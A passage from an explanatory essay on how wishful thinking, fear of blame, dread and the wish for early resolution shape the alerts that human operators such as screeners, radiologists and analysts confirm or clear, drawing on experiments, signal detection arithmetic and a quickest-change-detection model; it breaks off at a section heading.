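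Suppose the evidence supports some probability that a pattern is threatening, and the person settles on a probability lower by x. The lower belief brings relief from anxiety worth σqZx, but it reduces the expected prize by Mx²/2 and takes mental effort worth λx². The net benefit is greatest when x = σqZ/(M + 2λ). On a harmless pattern, the same shift moves the person towards the right answer, so the gap between the two kinds of pattern is 2x.

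With invented values of 1 for σqZ, 1 for M and 12 for λ, the gap is 2/25, or 8 percentage points. Raising the prize to 20 should cut the gap to 4.5 points. Doubling the harm instead should raise it to 16 points.

The prediction about clear evidence held in all four experiments that tested it. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 8 points for the hardest gratings and about 2.5 for the easier ones. The predictions about money mostly failed. Raising the prize from €1 to €20 in that experiment narrowed the gap by 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, raising the bonus from £0.10 to £8 left the gap almost unchanged, at 16.6 and 17.0 points. When the possible loss rose from £0.10 to £5, people reported more anxiety, but the gap widened by only 2.7 points, which was also not significant.

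Volunteers took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder when the bonus was high, so they had noticed it, but extra concentration is of little use once a grating has vanished after 150 milliseconds. In the fourth experiment's dot task, however, volunteers had up to 40 seconds and could count all 100 dots. A higher bonus raised accuracy in this task by 1.6 points. It did not reduce wishful thinking in the group as a whole, but it did among the 38% who said they sometimes counted. The 9% who always counted were right 88% of the time, compared with 73% for those who never did, and showed no significant wishful thinking. People chose whether to count, so part of that difference may come from careful people being less wishful anyway.

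Engelmann and colleagues therefore propose a revised model, in which people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by the ambiguity of the evidence, but not beyond it. If that is right, a bonus for accuracy will do little to help a screener who has only one unclear image. A second view of the bag, or enough time to examine the first one properly, should help more.

The fifth experiment gave two groups the same possible earnings but described the outcomes as losses to one and gains to the other. The usual gap appeared in the loss group but reversed in the gain group, where volunteers were about 5 points more accurate on patterns that brought no gain. Some may have been hedging, since a person who answers "no gain" can still win the accuracy bonus if the gain fails to arrive. Consistent with this, the reversal was small and not statistically significant among self-described risk-takers.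 Wishful thinking seems to require an outcome that people dread, which may be why earlier laboratory studies, which dealt mostly with gains, found so little of it.

### How far wishful thinking moves a criterion

In signal detection terms, recognising a threatening pattern is a hit and calling a harmless one threatening is a false alarm. With the higher bonus in the second experiment, the group's hit rate was about 60% and its false alarm rate about 23%, which gives a d' of 1.0 and a criterion of +0.24. The best criterion was 0, because the two kinds of pattern were about equally common and both errors cost the same.

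By the formula for the best criterion, the volunteers behaved as if the odds of a harmless pattern were about 1.3 times what the evidence supported. If the steady operator with a d' of 2.56 misjudged the odds by the same factor, the criterion would rise by only 0.1 and the cost of errors by about 1%. Wishful thinking has less effect when the detector is sharper, which agrees with the results on ambiguity. This is a rough conversion from group averages, but it suggests that wishful thinking is a problem mainly for doubtful images, and that a little of it does not much harm the results of an operator who is good at the job.

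### When anxiety produces more reports

The first model leaves out that bad news feels worse to someone who expected good news. In *Optimal choice and beliefs with ex ante savoring and ex post disappointment*, Gollier and Muermann (2009) build a model in which people weigh the pleasure of looking forward against the later disappointment. The longer the wait, the more the pleasure counts, so expectations should fall as the result approaches. They cite several experiments in which expectations did fall. An operator who will learn the answer within minutes might therefore lean less towards "harmless" than one who will never learn it.

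*Defensive pessimism* is the habit of expecting the worst to avoid disappointment. Engelmann and colleagues measured it with a questionnaire. Among volunteers who found the instructions easy, those who scored higher on it showed less wishful thinking, though on average wishful thinking was the stronger tendency.

Police officers provide the clearest case of anxiety increasing reports of a threat. *Shoot or don't shoot?* (2012) describes a video test in which 36 officers had to fire at suspects who drew a gun and hold fire when suspects surrendered. In the high-anxiety version, a cannon could fire small plastic bullets back at the officers, and they shot more often at suspects who were surrendering. Their eye movements did not seem to change, so the authors concluded that anxious officers relied more on what they expected to see than on what was in front of them.

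Fear alone does not seem to lower the criterion. de Voogd, Hagenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*, asked 52 volunteers to detect a faint grating. A coloured dot showed them whether they might receive a shock on that trial, but the shock was unrelated to the grating. The threat raised d' from 1.55 to 1.66 and left the criterion about the same. The volunteers' criterion did fall, from 0.53 to 0.20, after a run of trials in which gratings were common rather than rare, so the test could detect a shift. *The effect of anxiety and its interplay with social cues* reports a similar result from 71 volunteers who judged aggressive behaviour. The threat of a shock more than doubled their reported anxiety but changed neither d' nor the criterion. A frightened or surprised face on an onlooker did lower the criterion,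 perhaps because the volunteers took it as evidence about the scene.

Fear of doing badly is closer to what an operator might feel after a colleague's publicised miss. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes a visual search task in which the experimenters falsely told some volunteers they were performing poorly. These volunteers raised many more false alarms than a control group, with no significant difference in d', so they had probably become more willing to report a target. Volunteers told they were doing well raised about as many false alarms as the control group. Doctors or screeners may well refer too many cases after a scandal, but this experiment is only indirect evidence for that, because the volunteers had no career at stake and nobody outside the laboratory knew how they had done.

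### What decides the direction

One way to think about these conflicting results is to use the formula for the best criterion, which combines the base rate with the seriousness of each type of error. Wishful thinking raises the criterion by making a real case seem less likely, while fear of the consequences of a miss lowers it by making a false alarm seem less serious in comparison.

How optimism and anxiety affect reports depends largely on whether a report can prevent the harm. In the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues it could not, so participants gained only the bonus from recognising a threat and lost very little by holding a comforting belief. An officer facing an armed suspect may be able to avoid injury by shooting first, so treating the suspect as dangerous is a way to reduce the danger. Engelmann and colleagues leave to future experiments the question of whether the chance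 to avert a bad outcome reduces wishful thinking. This is probably the most important gap in the research for operators, since the purpose of their reports is to prevent harm.

*Adaptive function and correlates of anxiety during a pandemic* makes the same argument in evolutionary terms. A forager who flees from nothing loses a few calories, but one who ignores a real predator may lose far more, so natural selection favours a low threshold for alarm where predators are common. An anxious person's low criterion may therefore be a reasonable response to the harm that false alarms and missed threats would do to that person.

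A miss harms the passenger or patient, but it harms the operator only if someone discovers it and assigns blame. Since screeners seldom learn about their misses, false alarms may come to feel like the more serious error. A publicised miss that ends a colleague's career could make misses feel more serious within a week.

The table applies the formula to the steady operator, who reviews 95 real and 4,995 false alerts. In every row, a miss is actually 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and only the operator's feeling about it changes.

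| A miss feels as bad as | Criterion | Real alerts confirmed | False alerts confirmed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | +0.65 | 70 | 134 | 2,630 |
| 100 false alarms | −0.25 | 89 | 756 | 1,350 |
| 1,000 false alarms | −1.15 | 94 | 2,234 | 2,310 |

An operator who fears blame too little and one who fears it too much each cost nearly twice as much as the operator in the middle row. The overly fearful operator catches five more real cases but also raises almost 1,500 more false alarms.

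A tenfold change in how bad a miss feels moves the criterion by 0.9, about nine times as far as the wishful thinking in the second experiment would. Real people may move it less than the formula implies. In Locke and Robinson's tone experiment, volunteers moved their criterion only about a third as far as the payoffs justified, which here would mean a shift of 0.3. Even so, how an organisation handles blame probably affects an operator's reports more than the operator's private hopes do, and the organisation can change it.

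### Is optimistic updating real?

Tali Sharot of University College London and her colleagues have argued since 2011 that people learn more from good news than from bad when they revise beliefs about their own future. In their standard task, a volunteer estimates the chance of suffering some misfortune, such as a burglary, then sees how often it happens to similar people and estimates again. A figure lower than the first estimate counts as good news, and a higher one as bad news. People typically move their estimates further towards the figure when it is good news.

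Critics doubt that this shows optimism. Engelmann and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues (2016) and Burton and colleagues (2022) have argued that ordinary Bayesian updating, the correct way to revise probabilities, could produce the same results. In an invented example, a woman believes that the average risk of burglary is 40%, but she lives on a well-guarded street that halves her odds, so she puts her own risk at 25%. She then learns that the average is really 30%. This is good news, and she correctly lowers her own estimate to about 18%. But the task counts the new figure as bad news because 30% is higher than her original 25%, so her correct revision is scored as a move in the wrong direction and looks like optimism.

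Garrett and Sharot (2014) concede part of this in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*. Prior beliefs could account for the asymmetry when people revised their estimates of risk in the general population. But when people revised estimates of their own risk, the bias remained under different definitions of good news, including ones that should avoid the burglary problem. In a later reply to Shah and colleagues, *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, Garrett and Sharot (2017) report the bias for pleasant as well as unpleasant events and call the critics' methods flawed. Burton and colleagues then found asymmetric updating for events that were neither good nor bad, which is a problem for Sharot's side because wishful thinking could not explain it.

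In more recent studies, the asymmetry disappeared or faded under some conditions. Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018), in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, told about half of 35 volunteers that they would have to give a speech to a panel of judges after the task. The threatened group took in bad news better than the control group and no longer favoured good news. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* (2025) reports that the bias faded during the pandemic and returned afterwards.

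This is some evidence that the bias is real, since a statistical artefact should not come and go with people's mood. But the pandemic also changed people's starting estimates and their confidence in published figures, both of which could produce an artefact. The mechanism also differed between the two studies. The threatened volunteers gave more weight to bad news, whereas people in the pandemic gave less weight to good news.

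The question is still open, but designers of detection loops don't need the answer. Engelmann and colleagues assigned the threat to one pattern or the other, and every pattern had a correct answer, so differences in prior beliefs cannot explain the gap they found. Judging an image is also much more like their task than like estimating one's lifetime risk of burglary.

### Overconfidence and winning streaks

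Operators can also be too optimistic about their skill or luck. Protte, Fahr and Quevedo (2020), in *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design*, had 105 students fly a simulated drone over ten road junctions. Each extra pass over a junction had a 50% chance of improving the picture, by a smaller amount each time, and a 2% chance of crashing the drone, which was worth 400 points. Once the picture was worth 70 points, another pass would on average gain 5 points from a better picture and lose 8 from crashes, so the experimenters counted any further passes as overconfident.

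Students who saw the result of each pass flew too long at 44% of junctions and stopped too soon at 31%. Without feedback, the figures were 42% and 38%. The experimenters' rule ignores the fact that a crash also loses the pictures from later junctions, so some of the early stopping was probably sensible.

Feedback improved the students' earnings but also exposed them to the *hot hand fallacy*, the belief that a run of successes makes the next one more likely when the chances are independent. At 84 junctions, a student reached 70 points without a failed pass, and in 70 of those cases (83%) flew on anyway. At the other junctions, students flew too long 47% of the time. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because at some of the other junctions the student never reached 70 points and so could not fly too long. An operator who has correctly dismissed 50 alerts in a row might become overconfident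 in a similar way, although long runs of false alerts are expected when 98% of alerts are false.

### Tests on people at work

Nearly all of this evidence comes from volunteers. The police studies are the main exception, and *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force* (2026), a review of eye-tracking research, includes eight studies of stress. The methods were realistic enough to have a strong effect. In one group of experiments, the cannon raised average anxiety ratings from 3.1 to 7.1, and in another study, return fire reduced shooting accuracy from 85% to 80%. But an officer deciding whether to shoot has only a moment to act and is in personal danger, unlike a radiologist, who has minutes and is safe.

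Garrett and colleagues also tested firefighters in Colorado, who did the belief-updating task online between calls on their shifts. Of the 33 who started, 28 finished. Those who reported more anxiety gave more weight to bad news, as the threatened volunteers had in the laboratory. The researchers did not manipulate the firefighters' anxiety, so something else about the shift could have affected both their anxiety and their response to bad news. The questions were also about misfortunes in the firefighters' own lives, such as card fraud, rather than the emergencies they assess at work.

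Comparable tests on radiologists, baggage screeners or security analysts are hard to find. Engelmann and colleagues found an effect of a few percentage points and point out that researchers often celebrate improvements of about that size in mammogram reading, but no radiologist took part in the experiments. It would not be difficult to run a direct test in which working screeners judge the same archived images twice, once when they would have to answer for any miss and once when a second officer would. The difference in their criterion would show how much the blame matters.

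## How the wish to settle a question early changes when the operator stops looking

Wishful thinking draws an operator towards the comforting answer, but an operator may also want any answer, just to be done with the question. Many operators choose how long to examine a case, so this wish could make them stop before they have enough evidence. Economists have studied a related preference for *early resolution*, which means learning an uncertain outcome sooner even when the knowledge cannot change it.

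### When useless news is worth having

Under standard expected utility theory, if a person will win or lose a prize next month and can do nothing about it, hearing the result today is worth no more to them than hearing it next month. In 1978 the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus published a model in which the timing of news can matter. In their model, the value of the lottery is the average of φ(x), where x is the person's expected utility just after the date when early news would arrive, and the curve φ represents their attitude to the timing of news.

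Suppose the outcome is worth 0 or 1 with equal chances, and φ(x) = x². If the news comes early, x is either 0 or 1, and the lottery is worth (0² + 1²)/2 = 0.5. If the news comes late, x is still 0.5 after the early date, and the lottery is worth 0.5² = 0.25. Anyone whose φ is convex, meaning it curves upwards like this one, prefers early news. A concave φ reverses the preference. With φ(x) = √x, the lottery is still worth 0.5 with early news but 0.71 with late news. If φ is a straight line, the timing makes no difference.

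The Kreps-Porteus model describes a preference for early news but does not explain it. *Living with Risk* (Epstein, 2008) argues that the model does not fit anxious people well, though anxiety is an obvious explanation for the preference. For example, a woman with a risky investment that pays out in two years would rather swap it for a safe one than worry for that long, but she knows that with a month to go she would keep it. She should therefore want to make the swap binding today. People in the model never want to bind themselves, because they expect to rank their options later just as they do now. Epstein does not object to other explanations, such as that early news makes planning easier.

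### Waiting for an electric shock

Falk and Zimmermann (2016), in *Beliefs and Utility*, tested the preference for knowing early on volunteers in Bonn who might receive 30 painful electric shocks over four minutes. Each volunteer picked five of ten sealed envelopes, half of which held red cards, and the number of red cards decided whether the shocks would come. The experimenters varied the number required to set the chance of shocks below 1%, at 50% or above 99%. Volunteers could hear the result at once or 12 minutes later, three minutes before the shocks were due. Hearing the result could not help them avoid the shocks.

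| Situation | Volunteers | Share who wanted the news at once |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks, nothing to do while waiting | 92 | 76% |
| Shocks, a quiz that stopped before the wait | 30 | 80% |
| Shocks, a quiz that continued during the wait | 30 | 48% |
| €2 lottery, a quiz that stopped before the wait | 29 | 62% |
| €2 lottery, a quiz that continued during the wait | 29 | 69% |

Most people wanted to know, which counts against one prediction of Brunnermeier and Parker's theory. If people gain from hopeful beliefs, they should put off news that would end those beliefs.

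The quiz changed many people's minds. Some might have just wanted to concentrate on it, since it paid for correct answers. But a quiz did not put people off hearing about a small money prize, so the shocks must have played a part. An open question may be unpleasant mainly while a person is thinking about it, which would fit these results. *Information Gaps for Risk and Ambiguity*, by Golman, Gurney and Loewenstein, builds a model on this idea, in which unanswered questions capture attention. If the model is right, an operator with other cases to think about should feel less need to settle any one of them than an operator who has only one.

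The chance of shocks made no detectable difference to people's choices. The Kreps-Porteus model with φ(x) = x² predicts the same direction of preference, with early news always better, but the predicted advantage of early news falls from 0.25 at even odds to about 0.004 when shocks are almost certain or almost ruled out. The experiment recorded which option people chose, not how much they would have paid for it, so it cannot show whether the preference weakens in this way.

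Falk and Zimmermann let another 93 volunteers choose between hearing everything at once and seeing one envelope opened every three minutes. About 90% chose to hear everything at once. Opening the envelopes one by one also delays the news, but the delay alone should have led only about 76% to choose this, so people seem to dislike piecemeal news for its own sake. This result is less secure than the others because the abstract of the journal version, *Attention and Dread*, omits it and an experiment with prizes gave a different answer.

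In *The Thrill of Gradual Learning*, Gul, Natenzon and colleagues (2020) had 125 students pick one of three boxes, one of which held $10. When all the boxes would open together, 64% wanted them opened early. When the boxes would open one at a time, 59% wanted their own opened last, so that their chance of winning would either rise from a third to a half or drop to zero. With prizes in two of the three boxes, only 40% chose to wait. About a third of the students cared enough about their choice to refuse 50 cents to change it.

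In the Kreps-Porteus model, a person always chooses early if φ is convex throughout, always chooses late if it is concave, and is indifferent if it is linear. Fewer than half of the students fitted any of these patterns. As with wishful thinking, the choice seems to depend on whether people are hoping for a gain or dreading a loss. Most detection work resembles the experiments with shocks more than those with prizes, and its evidence usually arrives in pieces.

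### Dread, and people who would rather not know

*Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences* (Dawson and Johnson, 2026) measured dread using a British household survey that questioned the same people every year from 1991. The 13,969 participants said whether they expected to be better or worse off financially in a year's time, and answered questions that gave a well-being score out of 36. They scored 0.58 points lower in years when they expected to be worse off than when they expected no change, but only 0.09 points higher in years when they expected to be better off. Dread was therefore about six times as strong as pleasant anticipation.

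The "six times" figure is imprecise because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. The 95% confidence interval for pleasant anticipation runs from 0.03 to 0.16, and that uncertainty alone allows a ratio from about 4 to 22. Low mood may also cause people to expect money trouble. Still, the finding that dread is the stronger feeling seems solid.

The link to impatience is much weaker. Among 4,173 of the participants, a one-standard-deviation increase in the imbalance between dread and pleasant anticipation was associated with a drop of about one point on a 100-point patience scale. The scale covers behaviour such as sticking to a diet and putting off chores, so it does not measure how much people want news early. *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain* provides more direct evidence. In that study, 26 of 33 volunteers preferred to have a painful shock sooner and would accept more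 pain to shorten the wait.

Other people avoid finding out at all. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) combined 92 studies and six survey datasets, covering more than half a million people in 25 countries. About 30% of participants avoided medical information or were likely to. The estimates ranged from 24% for diabetes to 40% for Huntington's disease and 41% for Alzheimer's disease, though the last figure rests on three studies and is very uncertain. Avoidance was most common for these two incurable diseases, which would make sense if people are less willing to hear bad news they can do little about. But many also avoided news about cancer and HIV, where treatment can help. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein) also describes people who turn down free information that could improve their decisions.

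These findings are compatible with the shock experiment, where the volunteers were going to find out within 15 minutes regardless of what they chose. People may want bad news early if they will hear it anyway, but prefer never to hear it if they can avoid it. Dawson suggests in a University of Bath press release that the two preferences are connected, because people who dread a long wait for results may not go for screening.

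### When a decision ends the wait

In all of these studies of news, someone else supplied the answer, whereas an operator can end the wait by deciding. None of the experiments above tested whether wanting early news leads people to end a search early, so that link is an inference.

A decision also doesn't always reveal the truth, because nobody normally opens a cleared bag. A screener who wants to know the truth therefore has a reason to send the bag to be searched, one who fears bad news has a reason to clear it, and one who only wants to be done with the question can do either.

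The effect that early stopping would have on accuracy is easier to work out. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test for evidence that arrives one piece at a time. The operator keeps a running total of the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that the case is real, and stops when the total reaches an upper or lower limit. Suppose that real and harmless cases are equally common, so the total starts at 0, and that each look provides independent evidence with a d' of 1. On average, each look then moves the total by d'²/2, or 0.5, towards the correct answer.

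1. Put the lines at +3 and −3. A log-odds of 3 means odds of 20 to 1, so an operator who stops there is wrong about one time in 21, or 5%.
2. The total ends 3 points on the right side 95% of the time and 3 points on the wrong side 5% of the time, an average of 2.7 points in the right direction. At 0.5 points per look, that takes 5.4 looks.
3. Now move the lines to +1.5 and −1.5. The odds at stopping are only 4.5 to 1, so the operator is wrong 18% of the time, after an average of 1.9 looks.

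Halving the evidence required before stopping cuts the number of looks by almost two thirds and nearly quadruples the errors. This calculation assumes that the total evidence stops exactly on a decision line, but the last look usually carries it past. Allowing for this overshoot gives error rates of roughly 3% after an average of 6.8 looks with the full requirement and 11% after 3.2 with half, so the trade-off is similar.

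In the queue of 95 real and 4,995 false alerts, the operator starts from odds of 53 to 1 against a real case. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, confirming and clearing are equally risky when the odds are 100 to 1 against. A patient operator might wait until the odds are 20 times higher or lower than that, and an impatient one until they are 4.5 times higher or lower. Ignoring overshoot again, they would get these results:

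| Operator | Confirms at odds against of | Clears at odds against of | Looks per alert | Real alerts confirmed | False alerts confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 5 to 1 | 2,000 to 1 | 6.1 | 93 | 460 |
| Impatient | 22 to 1 | 450 to 1 | 1.9 | 88 | 1,970 |

The impatient operator misses about five more real cases and confirms about 1,500 more false ones. With costs like these, a wish to settle questions early mainly leads to needless searches, so it need not make an operator dismissive.

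However, the patient operator takes about 21,500 more looks over the whole queue. If a miss is counted as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the extra looks are worthwhile only if each is less than about 9% as bad as a false alarm. The gain is also smaller if the looks are not independent. A second glance at the same X-ray mostly repeats information from the first, whereas a new view of the bag or another page of a computer log can add a good deal.

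The same mathematics shows how discomfort could lower the lines. When real and harmless cases are equally common and both errors are equally bad, the best line A depends on how many looks an error is worth:

cost of an error ÷ cost of a look = 4 × (A + sinh A)

Here sinh A is (e^A − e^−A)/2. Lines at 3 are best when an error is as bad as 52 looks, and lines at 1.5 when it is as bad as 14.5. If an error is really as bad as 52 looks, but the discomfort of not knowing makes each look feel 3.6 times as bad as it is, the operator will be most comfortable stopping at 1.5. For everyone else, the combined burden of errors and looks goes up by 44%. But if each look really were 3.6 times as bad, for instance because passengers were missing their flights, stopping at 1.5 would be correct, and the operator would behave the same way in both cases.

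### Stopping too soon in medicine

*The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* defines *premature closure* as a clinician settling on a diagnosis without gathering enough information to rule out the alternatives. Doctors report it often. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, which drew on physicians' reflections on their own mistakes, it was among the three most common of seven types of error. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review, cites a study of intensive care transfers in which it was the most prominent bias. However, these judgements were made after the fact, and almost any stopping point looks premature once a diagnosis has turned out to be wrong.

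Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe premature closure directly in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*. They gave 58 medical students 12 written cases, some with a striking detail that pointed to the wrong disease. For example, one patient with liver cirrhosis had once had prostate cancer.

| Misleading detail | Diagnostic accuracy | Errors that matched the detail | Reading time per word |
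|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 13% | 0.49 seconds |
| At the start | 11% | 33% | 0.44 seconds |
| At the end | 17% | 30% | 0.46 seconds |

Students who saw the detail early read the case about 11% faster, as if they had already made up their minds. When the detail came at the end, accuracy also fell, but the small drop in reading time could have been due to chance. The instructions for all three versions asked students to work as quickly as possible and told them that first impressions are often correct. These instructions cannot by themselves explain the difference between the versions, but Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that they may have amplified the effect.

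A misleading clue can produce the students' behaviour without any wish for an answer. In the example with lines at +3 and −3, if the clue moves the total 2.5 points towards the wrong answer before the first look, errors rise from 5% to 61% and the average search shortens from 5.4 looks to 3.7, although the lines have not moved. Al Essa and colleagues similarly blame the misleading information and treat premature closure as its consequence. They also stress lack of knowledge, since in their earlier work doctors who knew the diseases well resisted such clues. In *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the experiment, Norman (2026) notes that there is little evidence that teaching people about biases reduces them.

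Radiologists have a related problem called *satisfaction of search*. After finding one abnormality in an image, they become more likely to miss a second, even one they would usually find if it were alone. The name comes from a 1960s theory that the first find satisfies them and they stop looking. Researchers did not test the theory for about 30 years, according to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, and the first test contradicted it, as radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes the idea that they stop early as incorrect. Two other explanations are that the first find primes people to look for more of the same kind, and that keeping it in mind uses up attention.

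Total viewing time can hide the fact that someone stopped searching early, because dealing with the first find also takes time. In a later study of chest CT, radiologists, most of them still in training, spent 9 seconds longer on the part of the scan that contained an obvious nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) review this history in *Satisfaction of search*, and in their own work they removed the problem by subtracting the time spent reporting. They hid faint faces in photographs of forests and asked 60 members of the public and a smaller group of working radiologists to find them, allowing an average of 30 seconds per picture. Both groups missed more of the hard faces when an easy one was also present. The effect was largest among people who stopped sooner after finding the easy face.

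This is good evidence that early stopping contributes to the misses, but some of the stopping may have been sensible. The picture set was designed so that a hard face appeared in a third of the pictures with an easy face and in half of those without one. Participants did not know these proportions, but anyone who noticed them would have had a reason to search less after finding the first face. This reasoning may not hold in a hospital, where two abnormalities in one patient may be related.

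Operators also search incompletely when they haven't found anything. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists never looked at the area around the cancer in more than a third of the cases they missed. One likely reason is that people give up sooner when targets are rare.

A security analyst could make both of the errors that doctors make. An analyst who learns that an employee is travelling may accept this as the reason for a strange login and close the alert without checking what the account did next. After finding one infected laptop, an analyst may stop searching and miss a second. The medical evidence makes such errors plausible in security work, but we cannot use it to estimate how common they are there.

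### Other reasons to stop early

Planners expect baggage screeners to use less than half of the time allowed for each image. Screeners may stop early because most images are easy, the queue is long, they are tired, or they want to be done with the question. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* lists low tolerance of uncertainty as a source of diagnostic error alongside excessive workload, interruptions and fatigue. These often occur together in hospitals. The experiments on students and hidden faces do not separate these causes either, because both deliberately put participants under time pressure.

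More staff would help operators who stop early because of the queue, but would do little for those who would stop early anyway. A rule fixed in advance, such as a second pass over every image, might work better for them. Epstein's argument suggests that some anxious operators would welcome such a rule, because they know they will want to stop once they are looking at the case.

In *Intolerance of uncertainty does not significantly predict decisions about delayed, probabilistic rewards*, Cobos, Quintero and colleagues (2024) gave students 100 trials in which they could take an immediate 50% chance of 4 cents or wait 5 to 20 seconds for a 70% chance of 6 cents. The students knew that taking the first offer saved no time, because the computer lengthened the pause before the next trial to compensate. A wish to save time therefore could not explain their choices. An earlier experiment with 50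 people had found that those who disliked uncertainty took the worse offer more often. Cobos and colleagues tested 313 people and found practically no relationship (correlation 0.01).

The students still took the worse offer on 31% of trials, giving up more than half of the expected value each time. Those who took it most often tended to discount delayed rewards heavily in general, which looks more like ordinary impatience than a need to escape uncertainty. However, the sums were tiny and the students had nothing to dread.

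A similar test could use working operators and threatening cases. Each archived case would occupy a fixed slot of, say, 60 seconds, with new views arriving throughout, and answering early would not bring the next case forward. In half of the cases the screen would reveal the truth as soon as the operator answered, and in the other half only at the end of the slot. The possible causes predict different results:

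| Reason for stopping early | Truth appears at the end of the slot | Truth appears on answering |
|---|---|---|
| Queue, deadline or real cost of delay | Uses the whole slot | Uses the whole slot |
| Effort or boredom | Answers early | Answers equally early |
| Wish to know the truth | Uses the whole slot | Answers early |

An operator who only wants to be rid of the question would behave like a bored one, so the experimenters would also need to vary the stakes to tell the two apart. If a mistake has worse consequences, a bored or careful operator should look longer, but an operator who finds the open question distressing may answer sooner.

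## Detecting a change from human decisions alone

Hurry or dread can distort an operator's judgement of a single case. Some systems use a long series of such judgements, as when a health agency follows doctors' diagnoses to find out when influenza has started to spread. Engineers call this *quickest change detection*, which means deciding from a stream of data when to announce a change, weighing false alarms against delay. The standard theory assumes that the data come from instruments. *Quickest Change Detection of Time Inconsistent Anticipatory Agents. Human-Sensor and Cyber-Physical Systems* (Krishnamurthy, 2020) replaces the instruments with people who care how they will feel while they wait for an outcome. Its results are theorems and computed examples, not experiments.

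### Plans that people do not keep

The people in his model behave as described in a theory that the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy published in 2001. The theory has two stages. In the first, a person does something that affects the second, such as paying a deposit, and has feelings about what is coming. Those feelings depend on how likely the person is to make each possible choice later. In the second stage, the person learns what the situation is and picks whatever is best at that moment. The earlier feelings are over by then, so they don't affect the choice.

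Krishnamurthy adapts Caplin and Leahy's example of a holiday. A woman can stay at a place she knows, which is worth 4 to her, or at a new place, which is worth 6sη. Here η is her belief that the new place would suit her, and s is the chance of a good review, which she will learn later and which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She can put down a deposit a, between 0 and 1, on the place she knows. If she then goes to the new place she loses 2a, so it is worth only 6sη − 2a. She therefore switches when

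s > (2 + a) / (3η)

Suppose that η is 1 and that the pleasure of looking forward to the known place is worth half of 4, multiplied by the probability that she will end up there.

| What she does first | Chance of the known place | Pleasure of waiting | Expected value of the holiday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays no deposit, reads the review | 67% | 1.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |
| Pays the full deposit | 100% | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
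| Pays no deposit, ignores the review | 100% | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |

Without a deposit, she will switch a third of the time. Looking ahead, she would rather rule that out, because certainty adds 0.67 to the pleasure of waiting and takes only 0.33 from the holiday. But she cannot just promise herself to stay with the known place, because when a very good review arrives, the waiting is over and the new place is better. Economists call this *time inconsistency*. The deposit prevents her from switching by raising the switching point from 2/3 to 1.

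Refusing to read the review works just as well. If she doesn't know s, which averages 0.5, the new place is worth 3, so she never switches. Anticipatory feelings can thus lead a sensible person to turn down free information. Krishnamurthy suggests that she might avoid the review even after paying the full deposit, for fear of being tempted to forfeit it. That cannot happen with these rewards, because her switching point is then 1/η, which is never below 1.

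He also gives a military version with the same numbers, in which an operator commits resources to a target and later either intercepts it or goes on tracking it. In the text, the resources are wasted if the operator goes on tracking, but the rewards subtract 2a for an interception, so the numbers fit resources committed to tracking. Under this reading, an operator who has invested in treating a target as harmless needs stronger evidence to change course, and may prefer not to look for it.

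Caplin (2011), in *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory*, works out when someone would refuse a test for an incurable disease. Suppose the test is equally likely to raise or lower the probability of being healthy by δ. Its emotional value is (α − β)δ², where α is the value of hope to a person who turns out to be healthy and β is its value to one who turns out to be ill. Someone who thinks hope matters more to the ill (β > α) prefers not to know, and wants the test less the more informative it is.

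Kim Witte proposed that a frightening message leads people to take precautions if they think the precautions work, and to avoid the subject if they don't. Caplin models this by assuming that taking a precaution also makes people think more about the threat. If a precaution makes someone think about the threat 50% more, cutting the risk from 20% to 5% still reduces their fear, but cutting it from 20% to 18% increases it. An operator who believes that reports rarely prevent anything may find alerts unpleasant to investigate for the same reason.

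### From a hidden change to a public belief

Krishnamurthy's main numerical example is abstract, so this section illustrates it with doctors who decide one after another whether to treat their patients as if an outbreak had begun. The agency sees each doctor's decision but not the test results behind it. Each step goes as follows.

1. If no outbreak has begun, one begins with a probability of 5%. Once begun, it continues.
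2. The next doctor runs a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time.
3. The doctor combines the result with the *public belief*, which is the probability of an outbreak given all earlier doctors' choices. The combination is the doctor's *private belief*.
4. The doctor chooses "outbreak" or "normal" treatment, whichever has the higher expected reward.
5. The agency works out how likely that choice would have been with and without an outbreak, and updates the public belief.
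6. The agency announces an outbreak or waits. If it waits, the next doctor sees the new public belief.

The agency tries to minimise

cost = d × expected delay + f × probability of a false alarm

In the example, d is 1.05 per step and f is 3, so a false alarm is about as bad as three steps of delay. During an outbreak, a doctor earns 5 for "outbreak" treatment and 4 for "normal". Without an outbreak, the rewards are 6.5 and 9. Choosing "outbreak" therefore gains 1 if there is an outbreak and loses 2.5 if there isn't, so a doctor chooses it only when their private belief in an outbreak exceeds 2.5/3.5, or about 71%.

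Krishnamurthy calculates that if the agency could read the tests themselves, it should announce an outbreak as soon as the probability of one passes about 53%, and wait at anything lower. When the agency has only the doctors' choices, he finds that the best rule has several thresholds, so the advice can go from "announce" back to "wait" as the evidence of an outbreak grows.

### Why more evidence can mean waiting

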